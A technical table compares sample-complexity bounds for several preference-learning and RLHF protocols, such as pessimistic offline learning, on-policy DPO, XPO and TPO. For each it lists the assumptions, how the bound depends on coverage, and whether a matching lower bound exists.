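| Protocol | What the bound counts | Dependence on coverage, ε and β | Main assumption | Matching lower bound |
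|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dataset with pessimism (Zhao, Ji and colleagues) | old labels | D²/(β·ε) | data cover π* | nearly, C(π*)/(β·ε) |
| Two-stage sampling (Zhao and colleagues) | all comparisons, in 2 rounds | D²/β² + 1/(β·ε) | reference policy covers every response | for the second stage |
| On-policy DPO (Kim and colleagues) | comparisons, in about ln(R/ε) rounds; ε is parameter error | max(R²/ε², C(R)·ln(R/ε)), with β about 1/R | linear softmax policies | no |
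| Designed and on-policy pairs (Kim and colleagues) | comparisons, in 2 rounds; ε is typical error in θ·φ | d·R²/ε², with β about 1/R | features of all responses known in advance | no |
| XPO (Xie and colleagues) | comparisons, one per round | C_cov/ε² | exact optimisation | no |
| HPO (Bose and colleagues) | new comparisons only | d·d_hyb/ε² as stated | linear rewards; the proof has a gap | no |
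| PSPL (Agnihotri and colleagues) | new comparisons; ε is plain reward | δ₂·S²·A·H³/ε² as stated | competent rater; needs an unstated coverage condition | no |
| TPO (Huang and colleagues) | new comparisons, with W old reward models | W²/ε² until ε reaches Δ | one old model is good | no |
| BRIDGE (Macuglia and colleagues) | total loss of plain reward over T comparisons, with n demonstrations | √(T·log(1 + T/n)) + √(T/(n·γ_min)) | expert follows the best policy | no |
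| warmPref-PS (Agnihotri and colleagues) | total loss of plain reward over T ratings, with old comparisons | √(T·s·log s) | old data contain every response; consistent rater | no |
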